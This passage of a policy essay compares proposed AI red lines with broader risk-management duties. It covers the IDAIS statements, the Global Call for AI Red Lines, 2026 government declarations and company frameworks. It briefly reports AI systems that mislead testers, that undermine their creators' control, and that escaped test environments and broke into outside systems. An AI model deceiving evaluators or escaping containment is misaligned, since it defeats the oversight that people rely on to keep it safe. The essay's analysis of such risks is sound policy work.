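- be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist
- act to increase its own power and influence "unduly"
- "substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
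- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause "serious" financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators "consistently" about whether it might cross one of the other lines

The prohibition on deception protects the rest, because a system that could fool its testers would make their results worthless.

Each of the quoted adverbs and adjectives excludes some harmful behavior from a red line. A model could give a weapons designer slight help or occasionally mislead its testers without crossing one. The cyberattack line covers only systems acting alone, so a model would not cross it by writing an attack that a criminal then launched. These cases worry critics of red lines, and a duty to keep reducing risk would cover them.

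IDAIS made other requests alongside its five red lines. The table sorts these requests by whether each would still be useful if no AI system could cross a red line.

| Request | Kind of duty |
|---|---|
| Governments immediately register models and training runs above a compute or capability threshold | Guards the line: registration is meant to show officials the most advanced AI and let them stop dangerous models |
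| Countries adopt shared requirements, and access to global markets depends on an international audit of their rules | Guards the line |
| Researchers work out how to test for each line before systems are likely to cross it | Guards the line |
| Developers show convincingly that their systems will not cross | Guards the line |
| Governments set up multilateral institutions with enforcement powers | Guards the line, but the institutions would also spread AI's benefits |
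| Developers and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety | Could do either |

The organisers also saw the requested measures as a way to ensure that nobody ever crossed the red lines, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), published by FAR.AI, the research organisation that housed the Safe AI Forum.

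The audit would examine a country's regulations, and its companies would suffer if the country failed. The United States already does something similar in aviation, where airlines from a country whose regulator fails an American assessment cannot add new flights to the US. The risk to its companies would give even a reluctant government a reason to act. Of the scientists' Beijing proposals, the audit would probably do the most to enforce the red lines, but the auditors would check only for rules that protect those lines.

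Developers could meet the burden of proof with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. These vary widely in difficulty, but the Beijing group accepted any of them if the result was convincing. Its wording therefore would not force developers towards the more understandable designs that Russell hopes for.

The spending request is harder to classify because the Beijing group did not say what counts as safety. The Oxford text, which set the same one-third minimum, listed alignment with human intentions and values, resistance to malicious users, and protection against rare failures. Work on rare failures could make an ordinary product safer, but a developer could spend a third of its budget on safety research and still sell a harmful chatbot.

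### Venice: thresholds beneath the lines

The Venice meeting in September 2024 focused on how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Its main proposal was a Safety Assurance Framework.

The framework would set early-warning thresholds at the levels of capability where a model may cross a red line or come close. States would require developers to test regularly for worrying capabilities, and independent auditors would have enough access to staff, systems and records to check the results. The response would depend on whether a model had reached a threshold.

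Above the threshold, the developer would submit a "high-confidence safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could also forbid further training or deployment until independent experts approved the safety case. After release, automated checks would verify that the case's assumptions still held and shut the model down if it was used outside the conditions it was designed for.

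Below the threshold, IDAIS wrote, models "require only limited testing and evaluation".

Suppose a regulator tests for the weapons red line by giving untrained volunteers a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a pathogen. With an internet search alone, 5% succeed. The regulator sets the red line at 40% and the early-warning threshold at 15%. If 20% succeed with a new model's help, its developer has to produce a safety case, which might argue that the model's filters bring the figure back to 5% and withstand attack. If only 8% succeed, limited testing is enough.

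The early-warning threshold is 15%, well below the 40% red line, because tests are imprecise. If 14 of 100 volunteers succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 9% to 22%. The model might be over the early-warning threshold, but it would be far below the red line. Without the lower threshold, an error of that size in a test near 40% could let a forbidden model through.

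This answers part of the critics' objection. The developer of a model between the threshold and the red line still has heavy duties concerning the same harm, so the Venice statement does not imply that everything short of a red line is acceptable.

If the companion chatbot's model gave no help with pathogens, it would score 5%, the same as an internet search, and fall below the threshold. Because the tests look for abilities related to the red lines, the model would then qualify for limited testing however many delusions it fed, a gap that the British duty on employers does not have.

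The Venice group also did not say how unlikely a catastrophe must be for a safety case to show that a design is safe. Once the experts had accepted the case, the developer would have no duty to reduce the remaining risk.

### Clauses that reach ordinary systems

A few clauses in the Venice statement apply to AI systems that are far from crossing any red line. The scientists suggested that developers or users report when they build AI into critical systems. For example, officials would want to know if a hospital relied on a model to set drug doses, even if the model could never replicate itself or help anyone make a weapon. The scientists also proposed a central database of AI incidents, but did not say whether it would record ordinary injuries or only near-catastrophes.

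In their broadest clause, the scientists suggested that states give each AI engineer a personal duty to protect the public interest, like the duties of doctors and lawyers. Under such a duty, an engineer who found that a chatbot was encouraging users to stop their medication could not drop the matter just because managers rejected a fix. The duty would also cover engineers who write CV-sorting software.

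But AI engineers, unlike doctors, have no licence to lose if they break a professional duty. The scientists offered the idea as one example of how states could encourage ethical norms, and did not say who would judge a breach. Such a duty would also put the burden on employees, who have less power than their companies to change a product.

### Shanghai and London: from future risks to present ones

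By July 2025 the scientists thought that deception was no longer hypothetical. In Shanghai they wrote that some existing AI systems showed the "capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' attempts to control them. Earlier statements had put such risks mostly in the future, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) noted. (Concordia AI works on AI safety in China, and its chief executive signed the statement.)

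The Shanghai group asked governments to require developers of advanced models to evaluate them rigorously, have people attack them to find weaknesses, and monitor them before and after release. It wanted red lines on AI behaviour that countries could verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. It also called for research into systems that are safe by design. The scientists justified all these requests by the danger of AI escaping human control, though research into safe design might well improve permitted products too.

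The London statement of April 2026 contains no red lines. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the statement's subject as AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. The English text, reproduced in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), has a more urgent tone than the earlier statements. The scientists expected non-state actors with minimal capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and thought some damage was already likely.

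In Beijing two years earlier, scientists in the same series had said that no AI system should be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. In London they reported that some frontier systems could execute offensive operations that once took specialists weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They did not say whether any system had crossed the Beijing line. They asked governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing and a delayed release, but did not ask developers to withdraw the models. The thresholds would rest on a "legal compact" as well as voluntary promises, and the delays might be temporary.

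A critic could fairly conclude that the red line failed as soon as systems came near it. The scientists could answer that the Beijing line forbids only attacks a model carries out on its own, not those a person directs. Either way, they turned to managing the risk of models that companies would go on selling.

The scientists proposed that developers let trusted defenders use a new model first, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them, and check the identity of people using the most dangerous capabilities. Governments would strengthen hospitals, power grids and other critical systems. For biology, the scientists wanted developers to filter dangerous material out of training data, and governments to require DNA manufacturers to screen customers' orders. They also wanted tiered oversight modelled on biosafety levels, which impose stricter rules on laboratories that handle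 more dangerous organisms.

Screening DNA orders and protecting power grids would be worthwhile even if no AI could help an attacker, since attackers existed before AI did. The London statement therefore contains more duties that apply below the red lines than the earlier statements, but only against deliberate attacks. It does not address the cases of the rejected job applicant or the man whose chatbot turned him against his sister.

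### Why the scientists stopped at catastrophe

The best defence of the scientists is that they set out to address extreme risks, not to write rules for hiring software. The Beijing statement opens with "catastrophic or even existential risks", and the participants included experts on those risks. Sebastian Hallensleben, who signed in Venice, also chairs the European committee that writes technical standards for AI, and Karine Perset, who signed at Oxford, led AI work at the OECD. It would be strange to infer from their signatures that they find biased software acceptable.

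Extending the Beijing group's list of red lines would prohibit more things without creating any duty for systems that remained permitted. Defenders can also point out that the group called the list "non-exhaustive" and promised to build on it at later meetings, but this gives them limited support for that reason.

The wording sometimes goes further than the defence allows. The Beijing group concluded that technical research and international governance together could mitigate "most of the risks from AI", which is hard to believe because its programme ignores discrimination, fraud and harm to individual users. The Venice group wrote that models below its thresholds needed only limited testing. It probably meant limited testing for catastrophic capabilities, but if a legislature copied the clause into law without that qualification, developers could conclude that most models need little scrutiny.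 The group could have prevented this misunderstanding by adding that it was leaving other harms to other rules.

### Who has acted on the requests

After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers. In Shanghai they also met officials and technology executives. These meetings did not oblige anyone to act.

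Some forms of registration exist, but the scientists deserve little credit for them. The day before the Oxford statement appeared, President Biden signed an order requiring developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. EU negotiators had settled the outline of a notification rule for very large models by December 2023, before the Beijing meeting. China requires providers of many public chatbots to file with regulators, but the requirement is based on the chatbots' influence on public opinion rather than their computing power.

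Lawmakers have been warier of the burden of proof, as the fate of California's SB 1047 and the stalled US Senate talks showed.

In September 2026, six American companies signed a White House safety accord that has no formal enforcement mechanism. On 13 October, some 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, wrote that voluntary commitments were not enough, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). They wanted an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. In several recent cases, models had escaped badly secured test environments and compromised outside systems. The Venice group had asked for an international body two years earlier.

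Not everyone thinks a new body is necessary. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, regards the incidents mainly as engineering failures. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems.

The multilateral institutions that the Beijing group wanted would need American support. The United States took part only at working level in a 2026 intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and its representative emphasised adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Where no law requires independent testing, it also depends on political goodwill. On 11 October the Trump administration lifted a block that had stopped American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models.

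Developers have adopted the idea of early-warning thresholds more readily, and several had something similar before Venice. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose researchers signed in Venice and Shanghai, published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators in July 2025. But signing a statement has not reliably changed what a signatory's company does. Zhipu AI, whose chief executive signed in Beijing, was among the developers that promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that made this promise had kept it.

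The request for a third of research budgets is the easiest to state, but compliance with it would be the hardest to check. A developer that spends $9 billion a year on research and development would have to set aside $3 billion. A speaker at a Shanghai forum that Concordia AI held in July 2024 suggested 10% instead. OpenAI made the best-known comparable pledge in July 2023, when it promised one fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead it, said the team had struggled to get enough computing power.

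Companies' accounts do not normally separate safety from other research, so outsiders cannot work out what share developers spend on safety. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that about 2% of AI research articles published between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety, but article counts are a poor measure of company budgets, and the field has changed since. A developer could also raise its share without doing anything new, by counting the filters and customer-abuse teams it already pays for.

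## What the Global Call asks for and what governments have agreed since

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* names no red lines and leaves the choice to governments, whereas the IDAIS scientists named five. In four short paragraphs, it asks only that governments reach an international agreement on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

The Call was probably easier to sign because it left out the details. More than 200 prominent people had signed by the launch, and the organisers now count over 300, along with more than 90 organisations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, both signed. The Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, signed as a company, whereas its chief executive had signed the Beijing statement only as an individual. The organisers also count 11 former heads of state and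 ministers. Nobody signed on behalf of a government, so the Call created no obligations for governments, which are the only parties that could meet its deadline.

Some signatories have written rules for permitted AI systems. Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Brando Benifei helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act. Their support is evidence that proponents never wanted only bans, but the Call's wording supports that claim less strongly.

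### What "build upon" commits anyone to

The Global Call connects the red lines to other rules in one sentence, asking that they "build upon and enforce existing global frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments" so that all providers of advanced AI are accountable to shared thresholds.

The word "enforce" could be read broadly to include duties on permitted systems, because some existing frameworks contain such duties. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which its 193 member states adopted in 2021, rejects social scoring and mass surveillance. It also asks governments to introduce impact assessments for AI systems, with measures to prevent, reduce and monitor the risks identified. If an agreement on red lines made that whole document enforceable, a city would have to assess the software it uses to allocate public housing, for example.

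But the sentence is about the red lines, so diplomats could build on UNESCO's Recommendation by copying its clause on social scoring and leaving out the one on impact assessments. The sentence also mentions only providers of advanced AI, and a company that sells a simple CV-sorting program may not be one.

The Call's phrase "build upon" doesn't commit anyone to duties below the red lines, although governments could still add them. A government could sign exactly the agreement the Call requests and later repeal its rules on hiring software without breaking the agreement.

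The Global Call warns of a much wider range of dangers than its proposed red lines would address. These dangers include engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and systematic violations of human rights. Mass unemployment would come from companies lawfully using AI to do work they used to pay people for. No red line could prevent that without banning useful software, so governments would need other policies, such as taxes or retraining, which the Call doesn't mention.

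### Ten examples, revised after the launch

The campaign's website adds a much longer FAQ, which needs some care as evidence. The organisers warn that its answers may not reflect every signatory's views. They have also revised it to describe workshops and reports from 2026, so most signatories cannot have read the current version before they signed. In their account of progress since the launch, they list Pope Francis among the leaders who have backed binding guardrails, but he died five months before the launch.

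The FAQ defines red lines as prohibitions on what is "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". It offers ten examples without endorsing any of them. Six concern what people do with AI:

- handing nuclear launch decisions to it
- using weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- deceiving people into thinking a machine is human
- generating child sexual abuse material or manipulating minors
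- manipulating large populations with superhuman persuasion

The other four concern what AI systems can do. They cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and systems that people could not immediately shut down if they lost control of them.

Not all the examples are absolute. The one on cyberattacks prohibits only the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. A developer could still give such an agent to vetted defenders, as the IDAIS scientists recommended in London in 2026. Deciding how much control is enough would require a judgment about residual risk.

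The same example covers a model that finds and exploits software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. A model that finds 500 serious flaws a month would be over the line if software companies could repair only 400, but the same model would be back within it if they learned to repair 600. A limit like this measures danger in a particular setting, much as Britain's limits on workplace risk do. It could be a sensible rule, but it differs from forbidding a behaviour whatever the circumstances.

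The organisers also treat company safety frameworks as early red lines, citing OpenAI's promise to halt development of models with critical cyber capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. That promise doesn't fit their definition of a red line because the halt is conditional.

### Harms that build up slowly

Only the example about children includes duties on systems that stay on the market. For AI products aimed at children, the organisers want mandatory child-rights impact assessments before release and continuous monitoring afterwards, because the harms "are cumulative and may not be immediately visible".

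Consider a tutoring chatbot that makes children slightly worse at mathematics because they stop working problems out for themselves. Suppose that it sets the average child back by 0.005 standard deviations a week, which is a tiny amount. Before release, the developer runs a 12-week trial with 200 children who use the chatbot and 200 who don't. The expected loss over the trial is:

12 weeks × 0.005 = 0.06 standard deviations

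With groups of that size, chance can easily push the two averages about 0.2 standard deviations apart, so the trial would probably find nothing. After two years the loss would be about 0.52 standard deviations, which the same test would detect. By then the chatbot might have millions of users, and nobody would know about the loss unless someone was still measuring it.

The prohibition in the children's example would not help with the tutor, because it covers only hidden or manipulative interactions, and the tutor has none. The duty to monitor would be useful even if no chatbot could violate that prohibition. It is the clearest example in the campaign's material of a duty that applies to conduct short of a red line.

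The organisers' reason for monitoring applies to many adults too. One rejected job application can't show that the CV software is biased, because the bias appears only as a pattern across thousands. The man whose chatbot turned him against his sister also came to harm over months of conversation. According to The Future Society, the experts at the Athens Roundtable, held in London in December 2025, recommended monitoring any AI system with a large user base. The organisers kept the recommendation only for systems that children use.

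The list of risks also leaves out some of what the London experts discussed. The organisers report that the same six risk areas "surfaced independently" at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The campaign convened the workshops itself, so "independently" is too strong. The London experts also discussed AI in control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice. None of the six areas covers their proposal to let people contest AI-influenced decisions, which would help the rejected job applicant.

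A campaign seeking terms that every government can accept has good reason to leave out contested subjects. It then has less reason to describe those terms as part of a wider system of risk management.

### Three pillars for a treaty

According to the FAQ, any treaty should have a list of prohibitions, an auditable way to verify compliance, and an independent body to oversee implementation. The best existing model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose verification body has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes.

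The Convention also shows the limits of such a treaty. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical factories to check that they are not making weapons. At a pesticide plant, they would look for signs of nerve agent production. If the workers were breathing harmful fumes, that would be a matter for national law, and in Britain for the Health and Safety Executive.

All three pillars protect the red lines. A verification body for AI would test whether a model could replicate itself, but could still approve one that reinforces its users' delusions.

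National governments would have more room to regulate risks beyond the red lines. The organisers want them to license advanced AI systems, audit their safety and impose severe penalties. A licence can carry conditions unrelated to any prohibition. The operator of a British nuclear power station, for example, holds a licence with 36 standard conditions on matters such as training, maintenance and record-keeping. Similarly, a government could require licensed AI developers to investigate complaints of psychological harm. But the organisers propose licensing as a way of putting the treaty into national law, so a government could comply with licences that cover only the red lines.

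The Future Society has a better answer in its work on AI incidents, which the Athens Roundtable discussed alongside red lines. Red lines would mark what must never happen, and reports of accidents and near misses would help governments refine those lines and add new ones. If hospitals kept reporting patients whom chatbots had persuaded to stop their medication, governments could respond. Some companies would probably fix their products before any new rule, as airlines do after reading accident reports. Still, the reports are mainly meant to improve the prohibitions. A company whose product caused many smaller harms would have to report them but would not be required to reduce them.

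### The timetable for 2026

The organisers' plan was less ambitious than the Call. Governments would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and write a fuller set into the outcome of a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, the organisers hoped for either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers launching them. A binding treaty would come later.

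The United States had already made this difficult. On 24 September 2025, two days after the Global Call's launch, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

That same day, Dutch prime minister Dick Schoof asked UN members for a legally binding agreement to keep nuclear weapons under human control, and Guterres supported the idea, according to WORLD's *Netherlands asks UN members to ban AI-controlled nukes* (2025). Schoof presented the proposal with broader guidelines on military AI that an international commission had drawn up. He was therefore asking for a red line accompanied by other rules, although only the red line would have been binding.

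Governments adopted a declaration in New Delhi that contained no red lines and was mostly about spreading access to AI and its benefits through voluntary cooperation.

The General Assembly set up the UN dialogue and a scientific panel in August 2025 and limited both to non-military uses of AI. This excluded autonomous weapons and nuclear launch decisions, the first two examples in the FAQ. The panel's reports must also be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so its scientists can describe how a model might help make a pathogen but cannot tell governments to forbid this.

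Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has also called for red lines. In 2023 he argued that governments should ban or suspend AI that cannot operate in line with human rights law until adequate safeguards exist. Like OpenAI's promise, this would allow systems to return if they can be made safe.

The organisers report that Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed guardrails for AI at a meeting in 2026. The clearest AI red line the United States and China share is still the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, which predates the Call.

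### Leaders call for control

On 21 September 2026, almost exactly a year after the Global Call, a group of governments issued their own call. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists its launch signatories as the president of the European Commission and 21 leaders from 20 countries, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. By the next day the number of countries had risen to 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). They included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

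The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems. They declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". This is the closest they came to a red line, but they did not prohibit any specific act.

They did ask for a good deal of risk management. They asked companies to develop safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access to do their work. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider creating an international institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

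The leaders addressed their request for "mandatory" tests to companies, and a company can drop a test that only it requires. Governments did not announce that they would pass laws requiring the tests.

The leaders' last request differs greatly from that of the scientists who met near Oxford in 2023, who wanted governments to shut down any system that crossed a red line. Under the leaders' proposal, crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting. The meeting could end in a ban, which states might accept more readily after seeing what a particular model can do, or it could end without agreement while the model stayed on sale.

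### Risk management without limits in Paris

France, Japan and Britain signed a more detailed text on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six governments and ten companies the next day. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

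The signatories promised to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, focusing on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also promised to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Policymakers promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

Developers made two fairly definite promises. They would build mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, and they would disclose their models' "capabilities, limitations, and known risks". Other passages are weaker. Developers would support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They only "recognize the importance" of continuous risk management and "acknowledge" the danger of people removing the safeguards from open models.

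The promise to disclose known risks could cover risks less serious than those any red line prohibits, because the declaration does not limit disclosure to catastrophes. If a developer's own tests showed that a frontier model encouraged delusions, that would be a known risk. Disclosing it might have helped the man's sister or a regulator. But the promise would not have obliged the developer to fix the model, and it doesn't apply to a small company selling hiring software.

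CeSIA, which helps run the Global Call, complained that the declaration was too weak. Stanciuc also noted that the signatories had set no shared limits on risk. A company could measure a serious danger, have independent experts confirm it, publish the result in the agreed format and still release the model without breaking the declaration.

Critics of red lines fear prohibitions without a wider risk management system, but Paris produced parts of such a system without any prohibitions. HSE's model needs both, since a duty to reduce risk doesn't by itself determine when an activity must stop altogether.

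Governments have known about the missing limit for some time. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the UK government. Two and a half years later, the Paris signatories said they still had to establish a common framework. Thresholds are hard to agree on because they determine which companies' models get delayed. A promise to test and report burdens the leading companies much less, since most of them already do some of both.

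### Bridgetown and a new deadline

Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown two weeks after Paris. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) describes the summit's aim as closing the gap between growing risks and many countries' ability to deal with them. More than 250 delegates attended.

At the summit, Guterres asked for a risk management framework within a year and called the existing protections fragmented. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he urged states to begin discussions, and he leaves office at the end of December. His deadline therefore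 falls during his successor's term, about 11 months after the Global Call's, and the agreement need not contain any prohibitions.

谭 (2026) reported in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* that Guterres also proposed that countries become better at testing whether AI systems work safely in local conditions. A diagnostic model that performs well in a Boston hospital may miss diseases that are common in Barbados, because its training data contained few patients with them. Red lines would not protect those patients, because the model would be nowhere near crossing one, and regulators in other countries would have little reason to look for the problem.

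The summit's own call to action mostly urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed that countries share regional pools of computing power, and Xinhua reports that they wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that a country unable to understand or regulate AI cannot protect its people. Her argument also applies to red lines, since a government without testers cannot tell whether a model has crossed one.

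Few opportunities remain before the Global Call's deadline. The United States, which has rejected global control of AI, hosts the G20 on 14 and 15 December. Britain holds the G20 presidency next, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to broker a global AI agreement.

Governments have so far produced risk management for advanced models without red lines, and none of the 2026 texts is binding. Critics expected governments to adopt bans first, which has not happened. They may still be right that governments choose whatever demands least, because voluntary testing requires less of governments and companies than a ban or an enforceable duty would.

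### A treaty that makes governments consider bans

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence combines prohibitions and risk management differently. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU, and it opened the treaty for signature on 5 September 2024, a year before the Global Call. The treaty protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it addresses biased decisions more directly than engineered pandemics.

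Article 16 requires each government that joins to adopt measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks of AI systems. These measures must take account of how severe and probable the harm is, apply throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also include testing before first use and consider the views of people whose rights the system may affect.

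The article's last paragraph requires each government to assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or another measure for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Suppose a government's social workers use software to predict which parents will neglect their children. Under Article 16, the government would have to examine how often the software is wrong and what happens to the families it wrongly flags. It should hear from parents where appropriate and keep monitoring the results. It might improve the software and continue using it. If it concluded that no version could respect the right to family life, it would have to consider a ban. The families would have some protection throughout, even before the government decided.

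Under Article 16, prohibitions come out of risk management, whereas the organisers of the Global Call want governments to settle the prohibitions first. Article 16 is therefore close to the third view, which starts with a continuing duty and treats the ban as its outer limit. It also avoids the critics' main objection, because a government that bans nothing still has duties concerning every system the convention covers.

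The drawback is that no line is fixed. Two governments could examine the same software, reach opposite conclusions and both comply. A government that wanted mass surveillance could assess the need for a ban and conclude there was none, though courts and other treaties might stop it. Leaving each government to decide is a serious weakness for self-replicating AI or help with biological weapons, because one country's mistake could kill people in others. The Global Call's approach makes more sense for those risks.

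The convention also has large gaps. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a government may choose between applying the convention's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures", so a private employer's hiring software might face much lighter rules. Governments don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security, and it excludes national defence.

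The convention binds only signatories that have ratified it, and it takes effect only after five have done so, including at least three Council of Europe members. The Global Call's organisers describe it as binding on its signatories, but none had ratified it when the Global Call was launched. The United States, Britain and the EU had signed it a year earlier, on the first day.

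## Company safety frameworks as the layer beneath the lines

While governments were negotiating, AI developers wrote their own safety frameworks. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* claims in its FAQ that red lines on AI behaviour "have already started being operationalized" in three of them: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. If that is right, a company whose model reached one of the lines should have stopped. An OpenAI model reached one in August 2026, so the claim can now be checked against a real case.

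### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", to explain how it would stay below them, and to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds.

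This last promise comes closest to a red line. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own safeguards, and the commitments were voluntary. In December 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. It found that the frameworks share most of their parts, including dangerous capabilities to test for, protection against theft of the model, and conditions for halting deployment or development.

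### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, OpenAI sets a High threshold, where a model would make an existing danger significantly worse, and a Critical threshold, where it could create an unprecedented danger.

OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, because attackers will look for ways around refusals. It runs automated tests first. If the scores exceed levels that OpenAI set in advance, its internal Safety Advisory Group can declare that the model has crossed a threshold, or order slower checks such as laboratory studies. The group then reads a report on the safeguards, including an estimate of the remaining risk, and recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

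For biological weapons, OpenAI compares the model's help with what people could do using the tools of 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, a model can't count as harmless merely because last year's model was equally helpful to a would-be attacker.

The three companies' rules on biological weapons are similar up to the first threshold and differ above it:

| | OpenAI (April 2025 version) | Anthropic (since February 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025 version) |
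|---|---|---|---|
| Below the first threshold | Tests before release, no special safeguards | Tests and ordinary safeguards | Regular early-warning tests |
| At the first threshold | Safeguards against misuse before release, and stronger security | Filters that block help with weapons, and stronger security | A safety case that senior managers must approve before general release |
| At a higher threshold | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Recommendations for the whole industry, and a published assessment of Anthropic's own risks | No higher biological threshold |

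In all three frameworks, the first threshold is an early warning, and the duties that begin there address critics' objections to red lines to the same extent as the duties the IDAIS scientists proposed in Venice.

How much the duties require is less clear. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the company gives no figure for what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that the safeguards sections set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI expects to keep improving its safeguards, but once it judges them sufficient, it has no ALARP-style duty to add further precautions, even inexpensive ones.

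### Harms too small or too slow to count

OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The hypothetical companion chatbot that fed its users' delusions did $5 million of harm a year. Even if "hundreds of billions" means only $200 billion, that harm would have to be 40,000 times greater to meet the economic threshold.

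A tutoring chatbot that gradually weakens children's mathematics would probably fail another of OpenAI's tests, which requires a harm to be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy. The harm would build slowly, and schools could notice and respond. In April 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework, partly because it did not meet the definition of severe harm. That September, by contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

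OpenAI responds that the framework was never its only policy. It also studies emotional well-being and bias in its products, investigates misuse, and publishes rules on how its models should behave. These efforts may help users a lot, but the promise not to release a model until its safeguards are good enough does not cover them, so a manager could launch the chatbot anyway without violating the framework.

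Nearly all the duties in these documents are therefore meant to prevent a handful of catastrophes. If no model could help with weapons, cyberattacks or runaway self-improvement, OpenAI's framework would require almost nothing. A small company selling CV-sorting software has no such framework.

### How the promises to stop have changed

Anthropic made the strongest promise and has since withdrawn most of it. Its first policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

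Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic explained that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, because tests often could neither show that a model was dangerous nor rule it out. It also thought that no company could achieve the strongest security alone, and that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

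Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks every developer should do. It has replaced its general promise to pause with a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, and outside reviewers examine some of the reports. An appendix describes when it would still hold back, chiefly if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Version 3.4 of the framework, in effect since 8 July 2026, has the same structure.

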